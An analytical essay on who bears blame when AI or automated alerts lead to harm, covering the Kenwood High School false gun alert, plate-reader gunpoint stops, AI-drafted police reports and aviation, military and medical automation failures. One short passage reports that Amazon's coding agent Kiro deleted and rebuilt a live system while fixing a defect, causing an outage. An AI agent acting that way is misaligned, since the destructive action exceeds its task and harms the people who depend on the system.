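A police officer who draws a gun because of an AI alert has often only heard about the alert over the radio. Each person who relays it tends to pass on the conclusion and leave out the doubt, so a score of 90% from the software can reach the officer as "a man with a gun". If the alert is right, the officer may be in danger.

A dispatcher's description of a person can greatly affect whether officers shoot. In 2020 the criminologist Paul Taylor published an experiment in which 306 working officers answered a simulated call that ended with a man pulling a phone from his pocket. Roughly six in ten officers shot him if the dispatcher had said he appeared to be holding a gun, compared with fewer than one in ten if the dispatcher had mentioned a phone. The experiment did not involve AI, but a mistaken AI alert can lead a dispatcher to give officers the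 same false information.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Baltimore County, Maryland, connects its school cameras to Omnilert, software that looks for guns. Taki Allen, who was 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, waiting for a lift home and eating Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed:

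- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issues an alert. The company's own monitoring staff had looked at the image, thought it closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it within seconds.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It is after hours, so that officer calls the local precinct.
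- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

The Banner, a Baltimore news site, published the same times, but it got them from school officials, so its timeline is not an independent check.

Allen said that about eight police cars pulled up and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel, and handcuffed and searched him. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (Tsui and Sottile) quotes what he told a local station: "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" The officers then looked at the picture. According to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, several concluded that the object looked more like a bag than a weapon. Seventeen minutes before the first officer arrived, the reviewers had decided there was no threat.

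The state's inspector general for education investigated how the cancellation was missed. The Banner reported that fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation came as a separate text, which a person zooming in on a phone could easily miss. The principal tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

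Officially, principals received these alerts only "for awareness". That seems unrealistic, since few principals would see a picture of an apparent gunman at their school and do nothing. According to the students' complaint, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert, and a screenshot does not update when somebody cancels the alert.

### Everyone's part had worked

Omnilert expressed regret but said "the process functioned as intended". The school superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to check. The police said their officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time".

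Each of these statements is reasonable as an account of one organisation's own step, but the failure lay in the handover between organisations. A company that sends doubtful images to a second reviewer will send some false alarms, and the school system's reviewers did catch this one within two minutes. However, WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

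The principal is the easiest person to blame, but a school spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol, and only later said that administrators should work with the central security office. The school system told investigators that it had trained principals in person, but it had no attendance logs to prove this. A principal who gets a frightening picture, a badly placed cancellation and perhaps no useful training is close to a moral crumple zone, although one successful phone call would have been enough to check the alert's status.

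Nearby Charles County sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its head of school safety told The Banner. Under that arrangement, the Kenwood alert would probably have ended at 7:06.

The officers also didn't know how often such alerts matter. According to the inspector general's figures in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's monitors filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded required a call to the police. Out of 10,000 flags, that would be 400 forwarded alerts and fewer than four police calls. The students' lawsuit says the software gave the crisp packet a 90% probability of being a gun. Some of the other alerts involved replicas, so the 1% figure doesn't measure how many showed something gun-like. Even so, an officer who knew only the score would have been badly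 misled about the danger.

A school can't ignore a small chance of a gun. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, where it allegedly failed to detect the gunman's weapon. Raising the alert threshold to avoid false alarms like the one at Kenwood increases the risk of missing a real weapon. Sending an officer to look may be reasonable when the chance of a gun is below 1%, but arriving with guns drawn is much harder to defend.

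The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes objects, not race or gender. But software that does not use race as an input can still make more mistakes with dark-skinned hands, and only a comparison of error rates would show whether it does. Allen's grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have called anyone about a group of white students.

### What a reasonable officer knew

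American courts judge police force by a test from *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 Supreme Court case. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, was having an insulin reaction and hurried in and out of a shop in search of orange juice. Police in Charlotte, North Carolina, then stopped him and injured him. The Court held that force is lawful if it was objectively reasonable from the perspective of an officer on the scene, without hindsight. Judges consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether they were resisting or fleeing.

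A false gun alert makes the crime look serious and the threat look immediate. If a reasonable officer would have believed the alert, the absence of a gun does not make the force unlawful. The people who led the officer to believe the alert used no force, so the test of reasonable force does not normally apply to them. A series of small mistakes can therefore lead to a legally justified use of force against someone who did nothing.

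Officers may also rely on what colleagues tell them. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that police could stop a man based on another department's bulletin, without knowing the facts behind it, because the issuing department had good grounds for suspicion. Without those grounds, the stop would have been unlawful, but the Court noted that the officers might still have had a good-faith defence in a lawsuit.

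At Kenwood, a facilitator from the police department had helped to cancel the alert. If the police can combine what they know to justify a stop, it seems fair that what one of them knew should also count against the stop. The officers' lawyers would answer that nobody had told the officers in the patrol cars that the alert was canceled.

*Barnes v. Felix* (2025) may help people in Allen's position. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule, used by some courts, that considered only the moment when an officer felt threatened, and told judges to look at all the circumstances. A court could therefore consider what the police did in the six minutes between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, including whether anyone checked that the alert was still active.

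### Number plates and drawn guns

Courts have more experience with automated number-plate readers, which compare passing cars with lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. In the Ninth Circuit case *Denise Green v. City and County of San Francis, et al* (2014), a reader had wrongly identified a city worker's Lexus as stolen. Several officers held her at gunpoint, forced her to her knees and handcuffed her.

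Several people acted on the error. Computerworld's *License reader lawsuit can be heard, appeals court rules* reports that the photograph was dark and blurry, and that the officer operating the camera radioed the number to dispatch without checking it by eye. Dispatch correctly replied that a vehicle with that number was stolen. The sergeant who stopped Green did not check her plate either. ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error* quotes the officers' conversation afterwards: "It's not a seven?" "No, three five zero."

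A trial judge dismissed the case, finding that the officers had made a good-faith mistake. The appeals court reversed the dismissal and allowed the case to go to trial. EFF, a digital rights group, read the ruling to mean that an alert without human verification is not enough to pull someone over.

In *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), the Ninth Circuit relied on *Green* to deny officers qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The court held that officers can be liable for a high-risk stop, made with guns drawn, when they have only a reasonable suspicion that a vehicle is stolen, so grounds for a stop do not automatically justify pointing a gun at someone.

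These rulings bind only the western states of the Ninth Circuit. They are also harder to apply to gun alerts, because an officer following a car can read its plate from a safe distance but may have to get close enough to be shot to check what a teenager is holding. The officer can still ask to see the image, and a dispatcher can ask whether anyone has cancelled the alert.

Wrongful stops of this kind continue. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) analysed 27 cases since 2018 involving fixed cameras, and the institute's list has now grown to 36. In nearly two-thirds of the 27, officers pointed guns before they realised the mistake. The institute, a law firm that is suing two cities over these cameras, collected the cases from news reports and court records. Stops at gunpoint are more likely to make the news, so they probably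 make up a smaller share of all mistaken stops. The total number of mistaken stops is probably much higher than the list shows.

About a third of the errors came from the machine. In the rest, officers entered the wrong information or misread its output. In Detroit in 2023, police looking for a Dodge Charger after a shooting went to the home of Isoke Robinson because she drove one, although they had no matching plate number. At least ten officers came with guns drawn. The city settled for $35,000, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘Wouldn’t Stop Crying’* (2025).

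### Suing the city or the supplier

Aurora, Colorado, paid a $1.9 million settlement after officers held a family, including a six-year-old, at gunpoint on hot asphalt, according to a summary of NBC News' *Black Family Including 6-Year-Old Held at Gunpoint Over ALPR Error* (2024). An automated license plate reader had matched the family's Colorado plate to a stolen motorcycle from Montana. A glance at the vehicle should have been enough to make the officers doubt the match.

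The officers themselves rarely pay. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in 2014 that governments had paid 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights suits against the police. This is good for victims, who are more likely to receive the money, but a settlement may cost the people who made the mistake nothing.

Since *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a plaintiff suing a city under federal civil rights law must show that a policy or custom caused the violation, not merely that an employee did wrong. Poor training can count, but only if it amounts to deliberate indifference to people's rights. One false alert will seldom prove that. A record of similar failures would help the plaintiff, which gives cities a reason not to keep one. The Institute for Justice found only one jurisdiction, Oak Park, Illinois, that publishes regular reports of plate-reader errors.

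On 17 November 2026 the Kenwood students, Allen and three friends, sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group that represents them, says on its page *Omnilert* that the students accuse the police of unlawful stops and searches, the schools of inadequate procedures, and the company of negligence. They want damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has proper procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. No court has ruled on these claims.

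*A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) treats the suit as a test of whether such companies are liable for false alarms. Omnilert's best defence is probably that it did not cause the harm, because its customer recognised the error and cancelled the alert, and a person then reported it anyway. The students can reply that this was a foreseeable result of sending alerts to many phones in a form that made cancellations easy to miss. The inspector general's findings support their criticism of the design. A judge might still put most of the responsibility on the school system, which decided who would receive the alerts.

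### How police and judges use algorithmic advice

Police officers do not act on every AI alert. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed trials of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police and published their findings in 2019. Of the 42 matches they could assess, staff rejected 16 as not credible. Of the remaining 26 people, four disappeared into the crowd and officers stopped 22, 14 of whom were the wrong person. If all 16 rejected matches were false, human review caught 16 of at least 30 errors, or about half. Facial recognition has improved a great deal since then, so wrong stops should be rarer even if human review is no better.

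Officers seem to check AI recommendations least when they already agree with them. In an experiment published by Friso Selten and colleagues in 2023, 124 Dutch police officers were more likely to trust and follow AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explanations of the recommendations made no difference. The officers kept to their own judgement, so this is not quite automation bias. It may be worse than automation bias for someone an officer already suspects unfairly, because a matching recommendation then looks like independent confirmation.

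Judges may hardly react to algorithmic advice. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues gave a judge risk scores for some arrested people, but not others, to use when deciding on their release before trial. The scores had little overall effect on the decisions. However, the judge could draw on a hearing and a case file, and had no reason to fear being shot. None of these studies tested how armed officers respond to a gun alert, but the radio experiment is a better guide than the Dane County trial.

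### Screening body-camera footage

AI can also help to investigate force after officers have used it. Police record far more body-camera footage than supervisors can watch, so most of it goes unseen unless someone complains. Companies such as Truleo sell software that transcribes the audio and flags possible insults, threats or uses of force. In a 2023 study of body-camera footage from traffic stops of Black drivers, Eugenia Rho and colleagues found that an officer's first 45 words helped to predict whether a stop would escalate. In stops that escalated, officers were more likely to open with an order and less likely to give a reason for the stop.

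Whether software like Truleo strengthens accountability depends on who sees its findings and what they must do about them. Seattle's police department dropped Truleo after its officers' union objected. Departments that keep the software often treat its findings as internal, so the public may never learn that it flagged an officer five times.

Such software can also miss important failures. The Kenwood officers explained the mistake to Allen and thanked him for cooperating, so a system that rates language might score the encounter well. The main failure was a cancelled alert, which would not appear in a transcript of what the officers said. A department that reviewed only flagged recordings could then claim to have screened all its footage and found no problem.

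### Reports drafted by AI

Software that writes police reports is more worrying, because *Graham* makes the officer's perception so important and the report is often the first full account of what the officer saw and feared. Axon's Draft One, launched in 2024, turns body-camera audio into a draft report that the officer edits and signs.

If an officer shouts "stop resisting" at a man who is lying still, software that drafts the report from the audio might write that the man resisted. The officer, tired and remembering a struggle, may leave the sentence in. At a trial two years later, it may be impossible to tell whether the claim came from the officer's memory or from the software. Other errors are easy to catch. A report generated in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background.

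In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, described body-camera footage of an immigration agent asking ChatGPT to write the narrative for a use-of-force report from a brief description and some images. Ellis wrote that this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain inaccuracies in their reports. A model given one sentence has to fill in the remaining details, and the result is likely to sound like a standard justification for force.

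The software's main selling point, that it saves officers time, is also doubtful. Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial in the police department of Manchester, New Hampshire, and found that AI drafting did not make officers significantly faster at writing reports. Draft One and its competitors may have improved since that 2024 trial, and a clear AI draft could still be better than a careless report written at the end of a shift.

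Keeping records of how AI-assisted police reports were drafted would make them easier to check. In 2025 Axon's Draft One did not keep the first draft, which the company said was deliberate. A California law passed that year requires police to disclose that AI helped to write a report, and to keep the first draft for as long as the final version. A defence lawyer can then compare the two to see whether the officer corrected anything. For uses of force, having officers record their own account before they see any generated text would be safer still.

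### British law and guidance

In 2005 police in London shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an electrician. Surveillance officers had followed him without being sure that he was a suspected bomber, but after the identification was passed on, the officers who shot him believed that he was. Prosecutors charged no individual, but in 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police of breaking health and safety law, and the judge fined it £175,000. Prosecutors could bring a similar case after police used force in response to an AI alert, without having to prove what a particular officer knew.

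An officer's responsibility for using force because of a false alert depends largely on whether an honest mistake must also be reasonable. British criminal law excuses force based on an honest belief, even an unreasonable one, provided the force was reasonable in the circumstances the officer believed to exist. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that police disciplinary panels should use the stricter civil test, which requires the mistake to be reasonable. In October 2025 the government announced that it would move those panels to the criminal test. An officer who honestly but unreasonably trusted a false alert would then have a stronger defence at a disciplinary hearing.

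The main British guidance on police AI is a covenant that the National Police Chiefs' Council published in 2023. It commits police forces to AI that is lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. Unlike the EU AI Act, it isn't legislation, and a person harmed by an alert can't sue for a breach of it.

The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, has more specific guidance on live facial recognition. An officer of at least superintendent rank must normally authorise each deployment in writing, and officers must decide for themselves whether to approach someone the system has flagged. An inquiry would therefore know who approved the deployment and who acted on the alert. A similar rule for gun detection would also need to cover cancelled alerts, because at Kenwood the people who judged the image correctly had no control over what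 happened next.

A case in the West Midlands suggests that senior officers can lose their jobs over AI errors even without a specific rule. In 2025 the region's police supported a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at a match in Birmingham, using intelligence that mentioned a nonexistent earlier match against West Ham. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told members of Parliament that the force had not used AI, then admitted that the error came from Microsoft Copilot. He retired in January 2026, after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him. Nobody had used force because of the error. Parliament could question the person in charge, and others could check the document that contained the false entry.

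## What aviation, air defence, driving and medicine show

Pilots, radar crews and hospital staff relied on automated systems long before armies had AI decision support, and investigators and courts have examined many of their mistakes in detail. These cases can help test two opposite fears about AI-DSS: that the person nearest the machine will take blame that belongs to others, and that nobody will be blamed at all.

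### Air France Flight 447

The idea of a moral crumple zone comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). Elish argues that operators who take the blame for a failure they had little control over protect the technology, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

Her aviation case is the Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched off, and the flight computers changed to a mode that no longer stopped the pilots from stalling the plane. One pilot, probably in panic, pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled.

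Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. But the plane's angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of factors, including training and the feedback the aircraft gave the crew. Elish found that American news coverage focused on the pilots. A typical report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about the icing and begun to replace the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

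Elish also gives an explanation that does not depend on the press. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard the autopilot on Flight 447 worked, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed. An armed force could set a similar standard in a contract for targeting software. If the software only has to display a recommendation and wait for approval, every wrongful strike counts as the approver's mistake.

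*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a civilian example. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad.

The French courts eventually moved the blame for Flight 447 away from the pilots. In 2023 a court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter because, according to DW's *France* (2023), it found "no certain causal link" between the companies' errors and the crash. An appeal court reversed this in May 2026 and called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", as Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports. It found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and that Air France had not trained its pilots for it,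 and the presiding judge said "nothing can be held against" the pilots.

In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to France's highest court, so the case is not over. The fine was only €225,000 for each company, the legal maximum. Still, a judgment has now corrected the misplaced blame in Elish's best-known example, 17 years after the crash. The correction depended on flight recorders that searchers recovered from the ocean floor, a published investigation, and families who could keep the case in court.

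### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the driver and had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

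The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The NTSB called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which Uber had done too little to counter.

The county's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to a neighbouring county. Its attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, in a one-page letter that gave no reasons. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer said a crash was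 inevitable once Uber decided to leave her alone in the car.

Vasquez fits Elish's definition only partly, because she had some control. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it, so her conviction isn't obviously unjust. The stronger complaint is that she was treated differently from the people at Uber who disabled a safety system and gave one person a monitoring job that people are known to do badly. None of them faced a criminal charge, though the company settled with Herzberg's family and stopped testing in Arizona.

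A civil jury can assign shares of responsibility, which a criminal court can't. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to find his dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Most of the $242 million was punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a judge upheld the verdict in February, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed Tesla's appeal as pending in July.

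McGee and Vasquez made much the same mistake, and in both cases the company had left a person to supervise software that could not be trusted to drive alone. The outcomes differ partly because Benavides's family and her injured boyfriend took Tesla to trial, where a jury could consider Autopilot's design. The prosecution in Tempe dealt only with what Vasquez did.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire on the aircraft.

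The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how the crew came to believe that the airliner was an F-14 fighter diving towards them. A sailor checking the aircraft's identification signal saw a code that Iranian F-14s used and announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The sailor had left the device set to the area around the airport as the plane flew on, so it may have picked up another aircraft. A second crew member then reported that the plane was descending, although data from the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing. Between 20 and 30 seconds after that report, Rogers gave the order to fire.

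Writers on automation have drawn opposite lessons from this. Crootof treats it as automation bias, in which Aegis mislabelled the airliner and the crew deferred to the label. Kahn and colleagues treat it as a case of people rejecting a correct identification. The investigation supports neither version very well, because the crew misread accurate data under great stress. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis's sensor data were accurate and that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify an aircraft's type.

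Crowe also wrote that Aegis "performed as designed", but he recommended redesigning its displays, including studying a way for the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A system can meet its specification and still make a deadly misreading likely. Saying that it "performed as designed" then shifts attention from the designers to the crew.

The crew did not take the blame in this case either. Crowe considered each mistake separately and found that none was critical. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact that the crew assumed to be hostile, and that the report of its descent was only one piece of information among many. Each mistake may not have been critical on its own, but it doesn't follow that together they made no difference. An inquiry that looks for a single decisive error will rarely find anyone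 responsible for an accident with several causes.

Crowe concluded that nobody on the ship was culpable and that Iran bore the principal responsibility because it had let an airliner take off into a battle. He recommended withdrawing the administrative censure that Central Command had given one officer, and the defense secretary agreed. The navy later awarded Rogers a medal for his time in command.

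Crowe was not a neutral reviewer, because his own first account had been inaccurate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had said the plane was flying too fast, diving, and outside its normal air corridor. David Carlson, an officer on a nearby frigate, also publicly disagreed with the verdict. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he says the ship's aggressive behaviour had earned it the nickname "Robo Cruiser", and guesses that its crew wanted to prove what Aegis could do.

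The United States eventually paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait when a Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack. They checked for a friendly identification signal, got none, and fired in self-defence after about a minute. Both airmen aboard the Tornado died.

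The British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Patriot crew had practised recognising threats but not false alarms, and they lacked equipment that would have given them a better picture of the airspace.

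On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew was ordered to make their launchers ready. The system was in an automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the people involved thought they were preparing for a decision about whether to fire, but the system fired without one.

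The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. That made some sense against a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, an error rate that looks excellent in a test can still be dangerous. Mistaking an aircraft for a missile on just one sortie in 20,000 would have produced about two false alarms.

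John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the losses for the US Army, blamed developers for automating whatever they could and leaving the rest to the operators. He also blamed senior officers for trusting the resulting systems uncritically. Neither government seems to have announced punishing anyone for either loss.

### Scapegoating and impunity in war

Devitt expects society to punish human operators after AI-related incidents and largely spare the people who create and deploy the systems. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armed forces tend to blame the killing of civilians on a few bad individuals when its causes lie in rules, training and procedures.

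A junior analyst's review of AI nominations has some of the features Elish describes. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish "trivial monitoring", in which a person can only accept or stop what the machine proposes, from arrangements in which the person shapes the result along the way. They argue that the more closely people and software work together, the harder it becomes to say who is responsible. An inquiry can therefore easily name the person who pressed an approve button, even though that person had little influence on the result.

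So far, though, the more common complaint about civilian deaths in war is impunity. Crootof describes the usual defence as "It's war. Accidents happen." Nobody lost their job over the Vincennes, and the Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul strike. It did discipline 16 people over the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan. Those penalties were light, but they did not fall only on the lowest ranks, because the 16 included a general.

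Navies have been much stricter when their own sailors died. In 1987, a year before the Vincennes incident, two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark, whose crew had failed to defend it. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that the captain and the weapons officer received reprimands and left the navy. In 2017, ten sailors died when USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker after the crew lost track of which console was steering the ship. The captain and a chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the new touch-screen controls both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Investigators also criticised the controls.

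That chief petty officer is probably the closest military example of a moral crumple zone. The comparison is based on a few cases, and a collision is easier to prosecute than a decision in combat. Still, captains in the Gulf in 1988 knew that hesitating had just ended two careers. Similarly, if analysts get into more trouble for missing a real threat than for killing strangers, they may learn to approve doubtful targets.

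Scapegoating and impunity both leave the procurement decisions, the staffing and the time limits unchanged. An army could easily move from one to the other, for example by blaming an analyst once a strike becomes too embarrassing to call an accident.

### Accident investigation and protected reporting

Civil aviation deals with this problem by separating the search for causes from the assignment of blame. The NTSB does not determine liability, and American law bars using its reports in lawsuits for damages. People may therefore have less reason to hide mistakes from its investigators. The separation is imperfect because newspapers and prosecutors can treat a "probable cause", such as the one in Tempe, as a verdict.

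Airlines also learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to their regulator. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

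The parallel with Minab is close, since the analyst's 2019 note about the school building never reached the people who needed it.

Relatives of people killed in a crash can also be compensated before anyone works out who caused it. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline on an international flight must pay proven damages of up to roughly $200,000 for each passenger killed, even if it was not at fault. It must also pay proven damages above that amount unless it shows that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The airline can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

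### The Boeing 737 MAX

Certification is the weak point of this model. Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false readings from a single sensor on each plane repeatedly activated MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Both organisations counted on pilots to catch a fault in this software, although few pilots had heard of it. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds, but the NTSB found that Boeing had not tested this with all the alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Boeing could say that the FAA had approved the aircraft, and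 the FAA could say that it had relied on Boeing's engineers.

After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened about three months after the estimate.

The legal proceedings did not establish very convincingly who was to blame. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. One of the two, Mark Forkner, was the only individual to stand trial. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request.

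After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, efforts to fix the problems succeeded more than efforts to punish those responsible. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, and Congress tightened the rules on delegated certification. An army has no outside regulator that could take its targeting software out of use in the same way.

### When diagnostic AI is wrong

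In medicine, the manufacturer took the blame for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If a technician typed a certain series of commands quickly, the screen could indicate that no dose had been delivered when one had, so the technician gave another. Elish thinks the technicians escaped blame partly because they had no way to see the fault. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

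Diagnostic AI is closer to targeting software because a doctor can see its output and disagree. Suppose software marks a scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and both miss a tumour. In the United States, the patient can sue the radiologist for falling below the standard of care, and the hospital for its employee's mistake or for adopting a poor tool. The patient can also sue the maker over a defective product, but the maker will reply that it sold the software to trained professionals who were supposed to check it. The maker's contract may also shift the cost to the hospital. Few courts seem to have ruled on such cases, so most of the evidence comes from mock jurors.

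In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. In some conditions, participants were more lenient towards the radiologist if they also learned how often the system was wrong.

Kevin Tobia and colleagues found in 2021 that accepting AI advice to give standard treatment protected doctors from blame, while rejecting unusual advice did not protect them in the same way. Both results give a doctor who fears a lawsuit a reason to follow the AI's advice. Software that records every recommendation could put an analyst under the same pressure. The record would show that an analyst who rejected a flag on a real launcher had overruled a correct recommendation, while one who approved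 a wrong flag had followed the software.

European law is moving some of the risk to makers. A 2024 directive treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable even without being at fault. The directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. The European Union has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, as Medsker and Virmani note.

### How far these arrangements fit war and policing

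Medsker and Virmani argue that holding someone accountable for an AI error works when the harm is distinct, the victim is identifiable, the cause is simple and a competent court is available. They cite a case in which a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay C$812 to a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a fare. Flight 447 suggests the cause need not be simple if investigators have good records and enough time.

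| Condition | Civil aviation | War | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public findings | Investigators normally publish them | Governments decide what to release, and when | Lawsuits, video and inspectors reveal some cases |
| Repeat events that people can compare | Shared reports and standard flight data | Many strikes, but outsiders seldom learn which were mistakes | Many alerts, but few agencies publish errors |
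| Victims who can bring a claim | Relatives can sue the airline and the manufacturer | Foreign families usually cannot | Victims can sue, though immunity rules block many claims |
| No adversary | Usually true | An enemy hides, deceives and exploits published weaknesses | Suspects may hide weapons but seldom attack the software |

Policing meets enough of these conditions to borrow much from aviation. The Kenwood students are identifiable, live where the error happened and can go to court. A police force could also report every false gun alert to a shared database without helping criminals much, but a duty to do so is mostly missing.

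These practices are harder to apply in war, chiefly because an adversary can exploit disclosed errors. An army that published exactly what its software mistakes for a school would show its enemy how to disguise a headquarters. Protected reporting could still work inside a classified system, because it needs only a trusted office outside the reporter's chain of command. It would not help victims, however, and protection is harder to justify for an officer whose mistake killed civilians than for one who reports a near miss.

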